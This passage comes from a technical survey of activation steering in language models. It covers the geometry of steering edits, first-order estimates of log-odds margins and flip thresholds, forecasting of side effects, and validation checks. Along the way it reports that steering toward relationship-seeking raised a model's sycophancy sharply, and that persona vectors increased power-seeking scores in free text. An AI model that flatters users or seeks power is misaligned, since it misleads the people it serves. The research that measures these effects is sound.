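The angle depends on |h|, so one steering strength produces different angles at different tokens. For example, if two activations perpendicular to v have lengths 50 and 100, adding a vector of length 50 in the direction of v gives them cosines of 0.71 and 0.45 with v. Activation lengths varied moderately in the Llama and Qwen models and much more in Gemma, so a single value of α can put some tokens in the linear region and others well past it.

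At a cosine of 0.7, rotation raised the perplexity of ordinary text much more than addition to the same angle did. Making the rotated activations 20 per cent longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed scores on the steering tasks by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Aparin and Gaintseva tried no larger increase, so even longer activations might have done better.

One suggestion is that a longer activation has more room for information other than the steered concept. The residual stream provides a possible mechanism. The next layer normalises its input, so it computes the same update for an activation y and for 1.2y. When the model adds that update to the stream, the longer activation changes direction less, and the information in the part perpendicular to the steering vector keeps more weight. At a cosine of 0.7 with the steering vector, lengthening the activation by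 20 per cent raises the perpendicular part from 0.71 to 0.86 of the original length |h|.

This doesn't fit easily with a result from Aparin and Gaintseva, who added the same vector at every token, rescaled each activation to its original length, and saw almost no difference from ordinary addition. Length seems to matter much more when a method forces every token to the same angle. Tokens whose activations have unusual lengths, such as the first token of a prompt in the Llama and Qwen models, might explain the difference, because adding a fixed vector turns a very long activation only slightly.

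### Curved paths

Rotation moves an activation along an arc instead of a straight line. This can strengthen the steering effect, but it doesn't by itself keep the model fluent. In Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, rotating every token to the same angle gave the highest task scores, even at a cosine of 0.5, but text quality fell at larger angles. Rotating every token by the same amount raised perplexity much more than adding a fixed vector did.

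After the last layer, the arc and the straight line pass through the same normalised activations, because RMSNorm discards the length. They can only reach the same margins. But measuring the edit by its angle instead of by α can make a first-order estimate much more accurate. Let θ₀ be the angle between h and v, and let Δθ be the angle, in radians, by which the edit turns the activation towards v. A small edit turns it by α|v| sin θ₀/|h|, so the slope per radian is g·v divided by |v| sin θ₀/|h|, and

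M(h + αv) ≈ M(h) + (g·v) |h| Δθ / (|v| sin θ₀)

This takes no more passes through the model than the ordinary estimate. In the two-dimensional example, the slope is 3.96 per radian.

| α | Ordinary first-order margin | First-order margin from the angle | Exact margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.068 | −0.004 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 2.60 | 1.27 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 5.77 | 1.92 | 1.87 |
| No limit | Grows without limit | 3.11 | 2.83 |

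The estimate is good because the margin after the last layer is a sine wave as a function of the angle. The second derivative of a sine wave is minus its value, so the curvature is zero when the two tokens are tied. The example starts close to a tie, so its error is smaller than it would be for a prompt with a large initial margin. At earlier layers, attention and feed-forward units add curvature that a change of scale can't remove.

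### Edits of natural and of usual size

A gradient describes the response to small edits, but successful steering may need edits much larger than the changes activations undergo in ordinary use. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a case in which an edit about as large as those ordinary changes had almost no effect, while the usual, much larger edit changed the model's answers.

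Such a result could come from two different curves. In one, the response is straight but shallow. If the log-odds start at −1 and rise by 0.1 for the natural edit, an edit 20 times as large takes them to +1 and reverses the answer. The gradient at zero predicts this correctly. In the other, the response is almost flat at first and becomes steep later, as when an edit shifts the weight of a saturated attention head. The gradient at zero is then close to zero, so it wrongly predicts almost no effect.

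Distinguishing these cases requires the log-odds at the small strength, because in both cases the answer stays the same at that strength and reverses at the large one. If the log-odds have moved by about a twentieth of the total change, the slope at zero was informative. If they have moved by only a thousandth, the edit works through something that the model's ordinary activations hardly engage, and no calculation based on g·v will find it.

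Some edits of natural size do have an effect. In *Belief Dynamics*, strengths between −1 and 1, which make the edit no larger than the difference between the two group means, changed the answer probabilities at a roughly constant rate. The size at which steering begins to work probably depends on the behaviour, the layer and how the vector was made.

### Separating the explanations

The limit under normalisation applies to any transformer with the usual arrangement, whether or not its activations lie near a manifold. It is still unclear why the response bends at moderate strengths. If normalisation after the last layer causes the bend, the bend's position follows from measurable lengths, since L = |h⊥|²/|v|². If the log-odds of single prompts bend at much smaller strengths than predicted, the later layers must be responsible.

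One could also compare edits of the same length and angle, some ending at activations that the model produces on other prompts and the rest at activations that it never produces. If the final normalisation causes the bend, both groups should lose the same fraction of their linear effect. If leaving the manifold of natural activations causes it, the first group should lose less.

The decay model could be tested more strictly. Xu and colleagues also measured the total probability of the two answers, which declines at large strengths, and modeled that decline with a separate version of D. If D measures the validity of an activation, the same D should fit both curves. One could fit D to the total probability and then use it to predict the log-odds, leaving only a, β and b as free parameters.

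Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from versions of GPT-2, and these models allow a more direct experiment. Without normalisation, the later layers' updates are no longer bounded, and the proof of a common final level fails. If the log-odds in these models still bend at the same strengths as in ordinary GPT-2, normalisation can't be the main cause of the bend.

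## From log-odds to choices and generated text

The first-order formula predicts only how much a steering vector changes the margin between two answers. Whether the model's choice changes also depends on the initial margin, so the margin can move without changing the choice. Even when the choice changes, the text the model writes freely may change little, because that text depends on every token in the vocabulary and on what the steered model has already written.

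### The strength at which the choice flips

Let M be the margin of the desired answer a over the other answer b. If the unsteered margin M(0) is negative, the model chooses b. The two answers tie where the margin reaches zero, so setting the first-order estimate to zero gives the predicted flip threshold:

M(0) + α g·v = 0, and therefore α* = −M(0)/(g·v)

In the two-dimensional example, M(0) is −0.566 and the slope is 0.634, so the predicted threshold α* is 0.89, while the exact tie is at α = 1. At a strength of 0.95, the formula predicts answer a, but the model still chooses b. Adding the quadratic term moves the predicted threshold to 1.00. The relative error of α* is roughly the reliability score at α*, which is 0.10 here.

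A negative α* means that the vector has to be subtracted to reach a tie. A very large α* lies outside the range where the formula holds, so it shows only that moderate strengths are unlikely to flip the choice. The margin may also turn back before it reaches zero. Suppose that the slope is 0.2, the curvature is −0.6 and the starting margin is −0.1. The predicted threshold is 0.5, but to second order the margin peaks at −0.067 and the choice never flips. With negative curvature, a tie requires

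(g·v)² ≥ 2 |vᵀHv| |M(0)|

The table gives first-order predictions for three prompts at a strength of 1. The probabilities compare only the two answers.

| M(0) | Slope | α* | Margin at α = 1 | Probability of a | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 2 | 3 | −4 | 0.002 → 0.018 | Stays b |
| −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.48 → 0.52 | Flips to a |
| −1 | −0.5 | −2 | −1.5 | 0.27 → 0.18 | Stays b |

The first prompt has ten times the slope of the second, and the formula may predict its margin perfectly, but the model still gives the same answer. On the second prompt, a small slope is enough to change the answer because the two options start out almost equally likely.

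The share of choices that flip in a dataset depends on how many prompts start near a tie. If steering raises every margin by 0.3, it flips the choices on prompts whose margins started between −0.3 and 0. If the density of prompts in that range is 10 per cent per unit of log-odds, 3 per cent of choices flip. In another dataset, where most margins start near −0.2, the same shift could flip most choices.

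The flip threshold α* also depends on the prompt. Under the law in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, examples of a behaviour raise its log-odds before any steering, so each further example lowers α*. The paper describes a sudden change in behaviour near a probability of 0.5. A choice between two answers switches there, although the log-odds don't jump.

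### When a third token wins

When a model generates text, a has to beat every other token, not only b. Write s(t) for the slope of token t's logit. To first order, a is the most probable token if

z(a) + α s(a) > z(t) + α s(t) for every other token t

Tokens whose logits rise more slowly than a's set lower bounds on α, and tokens whose logits rise faster set upper bounds. The result is a range of strengths, which may be empty. One Jacobian–vector product gives the slope of every token's logit, so finding this range takes little more computation than finding α*.

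Suppose that "No", "Yes" and "Maybe" have logits of 1, 0 and −1, and that steering changes them by 0, 1 and 1.5 per unit of strength. "Yes" passes "No" at a strength of 1, and "Maybe" passes "Yes" at 2, so the model answers "Yes" only between those strengths. If "Maybe" starts at −0.25 instead, it passes "Yes" at 0.5 and "No" at 0.83. "Yes" is then never the most probable token, even though it still passes "No" at 1.

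Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, the probability of every token unrelated to the target concept peaks before that of any target token as α grows. By the slope formula for log-probabilities, a token's probability rises while its logit's slope is above the average slope. This average increases with α because tokens with larger slopes gain weight. Tokens with smaller slopes therefore peak first, and those with the largest slope never peak. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that there is a "sweet spot" where the target tokens are the most probable, before a few of them take nearly all the probability. The peaks occur at different strengths on different prompts, so one fixed strength may miss this range on some of them.

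Xu and colleagues track the rest of the vocabulary with a second quantity, the utility log-odds:

U = log [(p(A) + p(B)) / (1 − p(A) − p(B))]

where A and B are the two opposed answers. In the second version of the example, steering at strength 1 raises the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" from −1 to 0 but lowers U from 1.56 to 0.44. "Maybe" is already the most probable token at that point, even though U is still positive, because "Yes" and "No" split their share of the probability equally.

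U is harder to interpret for longer answers. It measures the probability of two particular texts, so a fluent review worded differently from both counts as a loss of utility, just as nonsense does.

### What sampling adds

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so steering has no visible effect unless it changes which token is most probable. Sampling reveals some of the smaller changes. For the first prompt in the table, if we consider only the two answers, answer a would appear about 2 times in 1,000 samples without steering and 18 times with it.

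Small changes in probability can also accumulate over a long text. Suppose a response has 100 places where a warm phrase could appear, and steering raises the probability at each from 0.001 to 0.01, a change of 2.3 in log-odds. If the places were independent, the chance of at least one warm phrase would rise from 10 to 63 per cent. They aren't independent, because each token becomes part of the context for the next, and one warm phrase may make another more likely.

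This dependence on context limits what a gradient can predict about generated text. Teacher forcing gives the slope only for a fixed answer. If the fixed review begins "The food was" but the steered model begins its review with "Honestly", the gradients for the later tokens are computed in contexts that never occur in the model's review.

A first-order formula for free text does exist. Let S(y) be the score of a text y, such as 1 for a friendly response and 0 for any other, and let s(y) be the slope of the text's log-probability under steering. The probability of y changes at the rate p(y) s(y), so at zero strength

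rate of change of the average score = average of S(y) s(y)

where the average on the right is over texts that the unsteered model generates. If 10 per cent of those texts are friendly and their log-probabilities rise at an average rate of 0.9, the share of friendly texts rises by 9 percentage points per unit of strength.

This estimate is noisy, because s(y) adds up the slopes of all the tokens in a text. It also relies on behaviour that the unsteered model already shows. If only one in a million of that model's texts is friendly, 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain none and the estimate will be zero, even if a strongly steered model writes friendly text all the time.

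Adding the vector at every generated token also disturbs the text repeatedly. In *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), steering Llama 3.1 8B at every token to reduce toxicity raised the perplexity of its answers to ordinary instructions from 23.0 to 48.6 and their repetition score from 0.01 to 0.12. Steering only some tokens, at a rate of 0.2, brought these down to 27.2 and 0.03. But low perplexity doesn't guarantee that the answers are as good as before. Two judge models chose these steered answers over the unsteered ones only 40 and 42 per cent of the time, hardly more than the 38 and 40 per cent for steering at every token.

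*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes a different schedule, in which steering starts strong and weakens as the text grows. For a fixed answer, the first-order prediction of the change under such a schedule is the sum of αᵢ gᵢ·v over token positions i, where αᵢ is the steering strength and gᵢ is the gradient at position i. But this sum doesn't predict which tokens the model will generate.

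### Smooth log-odds, little change in behaviour

Xu and colleagues found that log-odds and behaviour can diverge widely. Their decay model closely fitted the log-odds curves for difference-in-means steering on the psychopathy questions, but this steering raised accuracy, the share of questions answered as the persona would, only from 50 to 53 per cent on Gemma and from 50 to 55 per cent on Qwen. Steering with vectors trained by gradient descent gave accuracies between 97 and 99 per cent on Gemma and between 88 and 98 per cent on Qwen.

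These results are compatible because a formula can fit a curve that rises smoothly by 0.1 as well as one that rises by 10. The test had 100 questions, so the gains were a net three and five questions, too few to distinguish from no effect.

The unsteered model may also be answering "No" to every question, which would explain its score of exactly 50 per cent if the test questions are balanced like the persona datasets described earlier. A model that consistently rejected the persona would score close to zero. If the model does always answer "No", steering has to overcome a large starting margin on half of the questions without making its answers to the others wrong. The margins on individual questions could confirm this, but the accuracies alone can't.

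The methods rank differently on free text. Xu and colleagues had another language model score responses for power-seeking from 0 to 4, and the table gives their results for Gemma. SPLIT, their own training method, raises the preference log-odds and is designed to keep both answers probable. The DPO vector comes from preference training.

| Steering vector | Psychopathy accuracy (%) | Power-seeking in free text |
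|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1.87 |
| Difference in means | 53 | 2.95 |
| DPO | 99 | 1.93 |
| SPLIT | 99 | 3.62 |

The difference-in-means method barely changed the choices but had a clear effect on free text, and DPO did the reverse. The table's two columns cover different behaviours, so they don't show one vector succeeding on one measure and failing on the other for the same behaviour. Still, two-answer accuracy alone would have put DPO level with SPLIT.

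Some behaviours are hard to steer even after tuning. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tuned the layer and strength for many style traits on two models, then scored the results with the same tasks and judge used for tuning. Even in this favourable test, some vectors produced very little of the trait or made the text incoherent. Bullet points and a formal tone were among the easiest traits on both models, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. This may be because a fixed vector can favour bullet symbols at any point, whereas the right word for a rhyme depends on earlier lines.

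### Choosing a range of strengths

Log-odds and generated text can be used in sequence, as in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people respond to friendly chatbots. The researchers used a variant of DPO, partly on multi-turn conversations, to train candidate vectors for increasing or decreasing Llama-3.1-70B's relationship-building behavior toward its user.

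The researchers first tested steering strengths from −20 to 20 on 245 held-out examples. For each strength, they measured perplexity and the log-probability of the relationship-seeking answer minus that of the opposite answer. These measurements narrowed the strengths to a stable range of −2 to 2. They then generated responses within that range and had GPT-4o score them for relationship-seeking and coherence and rank them in pairs. The final vector produced a steep rise in these rankings with little loss of coherence.

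Two further checks narrowed the range to between −1 and 1. In that range, scores on most of 12 standard benchmarks stayed within 2 to 5 per cent of the unsteered scores, but they dropped more at ±1.5. In a calibration study, 297 people rated conversations at seven steering strengths. Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with strength, and coherence showed no significant trend. The final range was half as wide as the one based on log-probabilities and perplexity.

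On the benchmarks, sycophancy also rose from 37 per cent at a strength of −1.5 to 89 per cent at 1.5, a side effect that a coherence score would miss. Although the model's behaviour changed linearly, users' reactions did not. In the main trial, people found the model most engaging at a strength of 0.5, not at 1.

### Forecasting side effects

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) try to predict, before steering, how a model's free text will change. They study 67 behaviours, such as concision, empathy and refusal, on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each vector, they predict which other behaviours will change most and whether each will increase or decrease.

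The true effects were measured by steering each model at five strengths on up to 96 prompts and generating four responses per prompt at each strength, for a total of about 128,000 responses per model. A judge model scored every response for all 67 behaviours. The effect of a vector on a behaviour is the slope of that behaviour's score against steering strength. Steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others.

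The forecast needs only between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered responses per model. From these, Ong and colleagues fit a matrix W that predicts the activation four to five layers after the edit from the activation at the edited layer. They also fit a linear probe r for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from the later activation. The forecast for a steering vector v is

r·(Wv) = (Wᵀr)·v

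The vector Wᵀr takes the place of the gradient g, but neither it nor any other predictor in the study is a gradient. W and r are fitted by regression, so like the tuned lens they capture which activations and scores occur together in ordinary text, not what a change in the activation causes. If friendly responses also tend to be long, the friendliness probe may partly detect length. In that case, the method will predict that a vector makes responses friendlier when it only makes them longer.

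The forecasts ranked the side effects with average correlations of 0.27 to 0.39, depending on the model and on whether the vector or the affected behaviour was new. Ranking them by the cosine between two steering vectors, a common rule of thumb, gave 0.14 to 0.28. Noise in the measurements would limit even a perfect forecast to a correlation of about 0.8 or 0.9.

Each behaviour's average response to other steering vectors was better than the forecast at identifying the largest effects. Of the five behaviours the forecast ranked highest, 25 to 34 per cent were among the largest tenth of true effects, compared with 42 to 54 per cent of the five ranked highest by the averages. But calculating these averages requires results from steered models.

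The direction of a side effect was easier to forecast. Among the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, the forecast had the right sign in 68 to 78 per cent, whereas always guessing the more common sign was right in 50 to 58 per cent. However, the cosine was right in 66 to 75 per cent, and the difference between it and the forecast was not statistically significant on any model. The forecast's clearer advantage is that it also works for behaviours that have a probe but no working steering vector.

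The cosine between v_A and v_B is the same whichever vector one adds, so it also cannot predict when the two effects differ. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs where both were significant. The first-order formula allows for this because the effect of v_A on B is g_B·v_A, while the effect of v_B on A is g_A·v_B.

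Replacing Wv with the activation change measured in a steered run improved the forecasts only slightly, so most of the error seems to come from the probes. The judge is another source of uncertainty. Its rankings reached the preset level of agreement with one human rater, a study author, for only four of 15 behaviours.

### Checking a prediction

To test a gradient estimate, one can begin with small steps in both directions. For a small strength ε,

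g·v ≈ (M(h + εv) − M(h − εv)) / (2ε)

The curvature cancels because it changes both margins equally. In the two-dimensional example with ε = 0.5, the two-sided estimate is 0.633, close to the true slope of 0.634, while a single positive step gives 0.599. If the two-sided estimate disagrees with the gradient even for small steps, the code probably has a mistake, such as adding the vector at the wrong layer or position. If they agree for small steps but the prediction fails at full strength, the response is not linear over that range.

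Random vectors of the same length as v show how much of the effect depends on direction. Their slopes are typically about |g||v|/√d. With the earlier values of |g| = 0.5, |v| = 20 and d = 4,096, this is 0.16, so a slope of 0.5 is about three times the typical random one. The formula should also predict the random vectors' small effects, including their signs. Ong and colleagues found that random directions changed the judge's scores for free text by about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, while the median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25.

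Two vectors of equal length can disturb the model by different amounts. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) therefore compares 14 directions at strengths that produce the same side effect. It predicts each direction's effect on the margin from its cosine with the difference-in-means vector, which amounts to assuming that the gradient is parallel to that vector. The correlation between predicted and measured effects ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 across the six combinations of concept and model.

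However, some of the predicted effect sizes were wrong. For sentiment, one direction had 1.29 times the effect of the difference-in-means vector on Llama and 1.51 times on Qwen, but the predictions were 1.12 and 1.19. The component perpendicular to the difference in means must therefore have had an effect too, and a measured gradient would include it.

Testing on held-out prompts helps catch settings that work only on the data used to choose them. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) builds its vector from half of 100 prompts and steers the model on the other half. It uses greedy decoding, so random sampling can't cause differences between outputs, and includes a run at zero strength to detect any drift in the software. To test a gradient estimate, one can also record each held-out prompt's predicted margin and flip threshold before steering, then count how many signs and choices it predicted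 correctly.

A change in a model's choices can still reflect a general preference for one answer. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which also tests on held-out data, separates a model's tendency to act from its ability to tell when it should act. A vector that makes the model say "Yes" more often can increase that tendency without improving that ability.

Free text needs separate scores for behaviour and coherence, because a response can show the desired trait and still make no sense. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures how improbable the first 50 tokens of each steered response are under the unsteered model. The 50-token limit makes responses of different lengths comparable but misses later failures, so it helps to measure response length too. At strengths of 4 and above, adding a fixed compassion vector lengthened responses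 from about 360 to 1,000 tokens, whereas honesty steering left the length stable.

Steering can also change the topic. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) steered the tense and aspect of verbs and compared steered with unsteered outputs, using only cases where the grammar had changed as intended. The average BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, was 0.77 when the model was asked to translate a sentence into another tense, but 0.56 when it could write any sentence. Some of those freely written sentences had the right tense but a completely different topic, which none of the study's four main measures detected.
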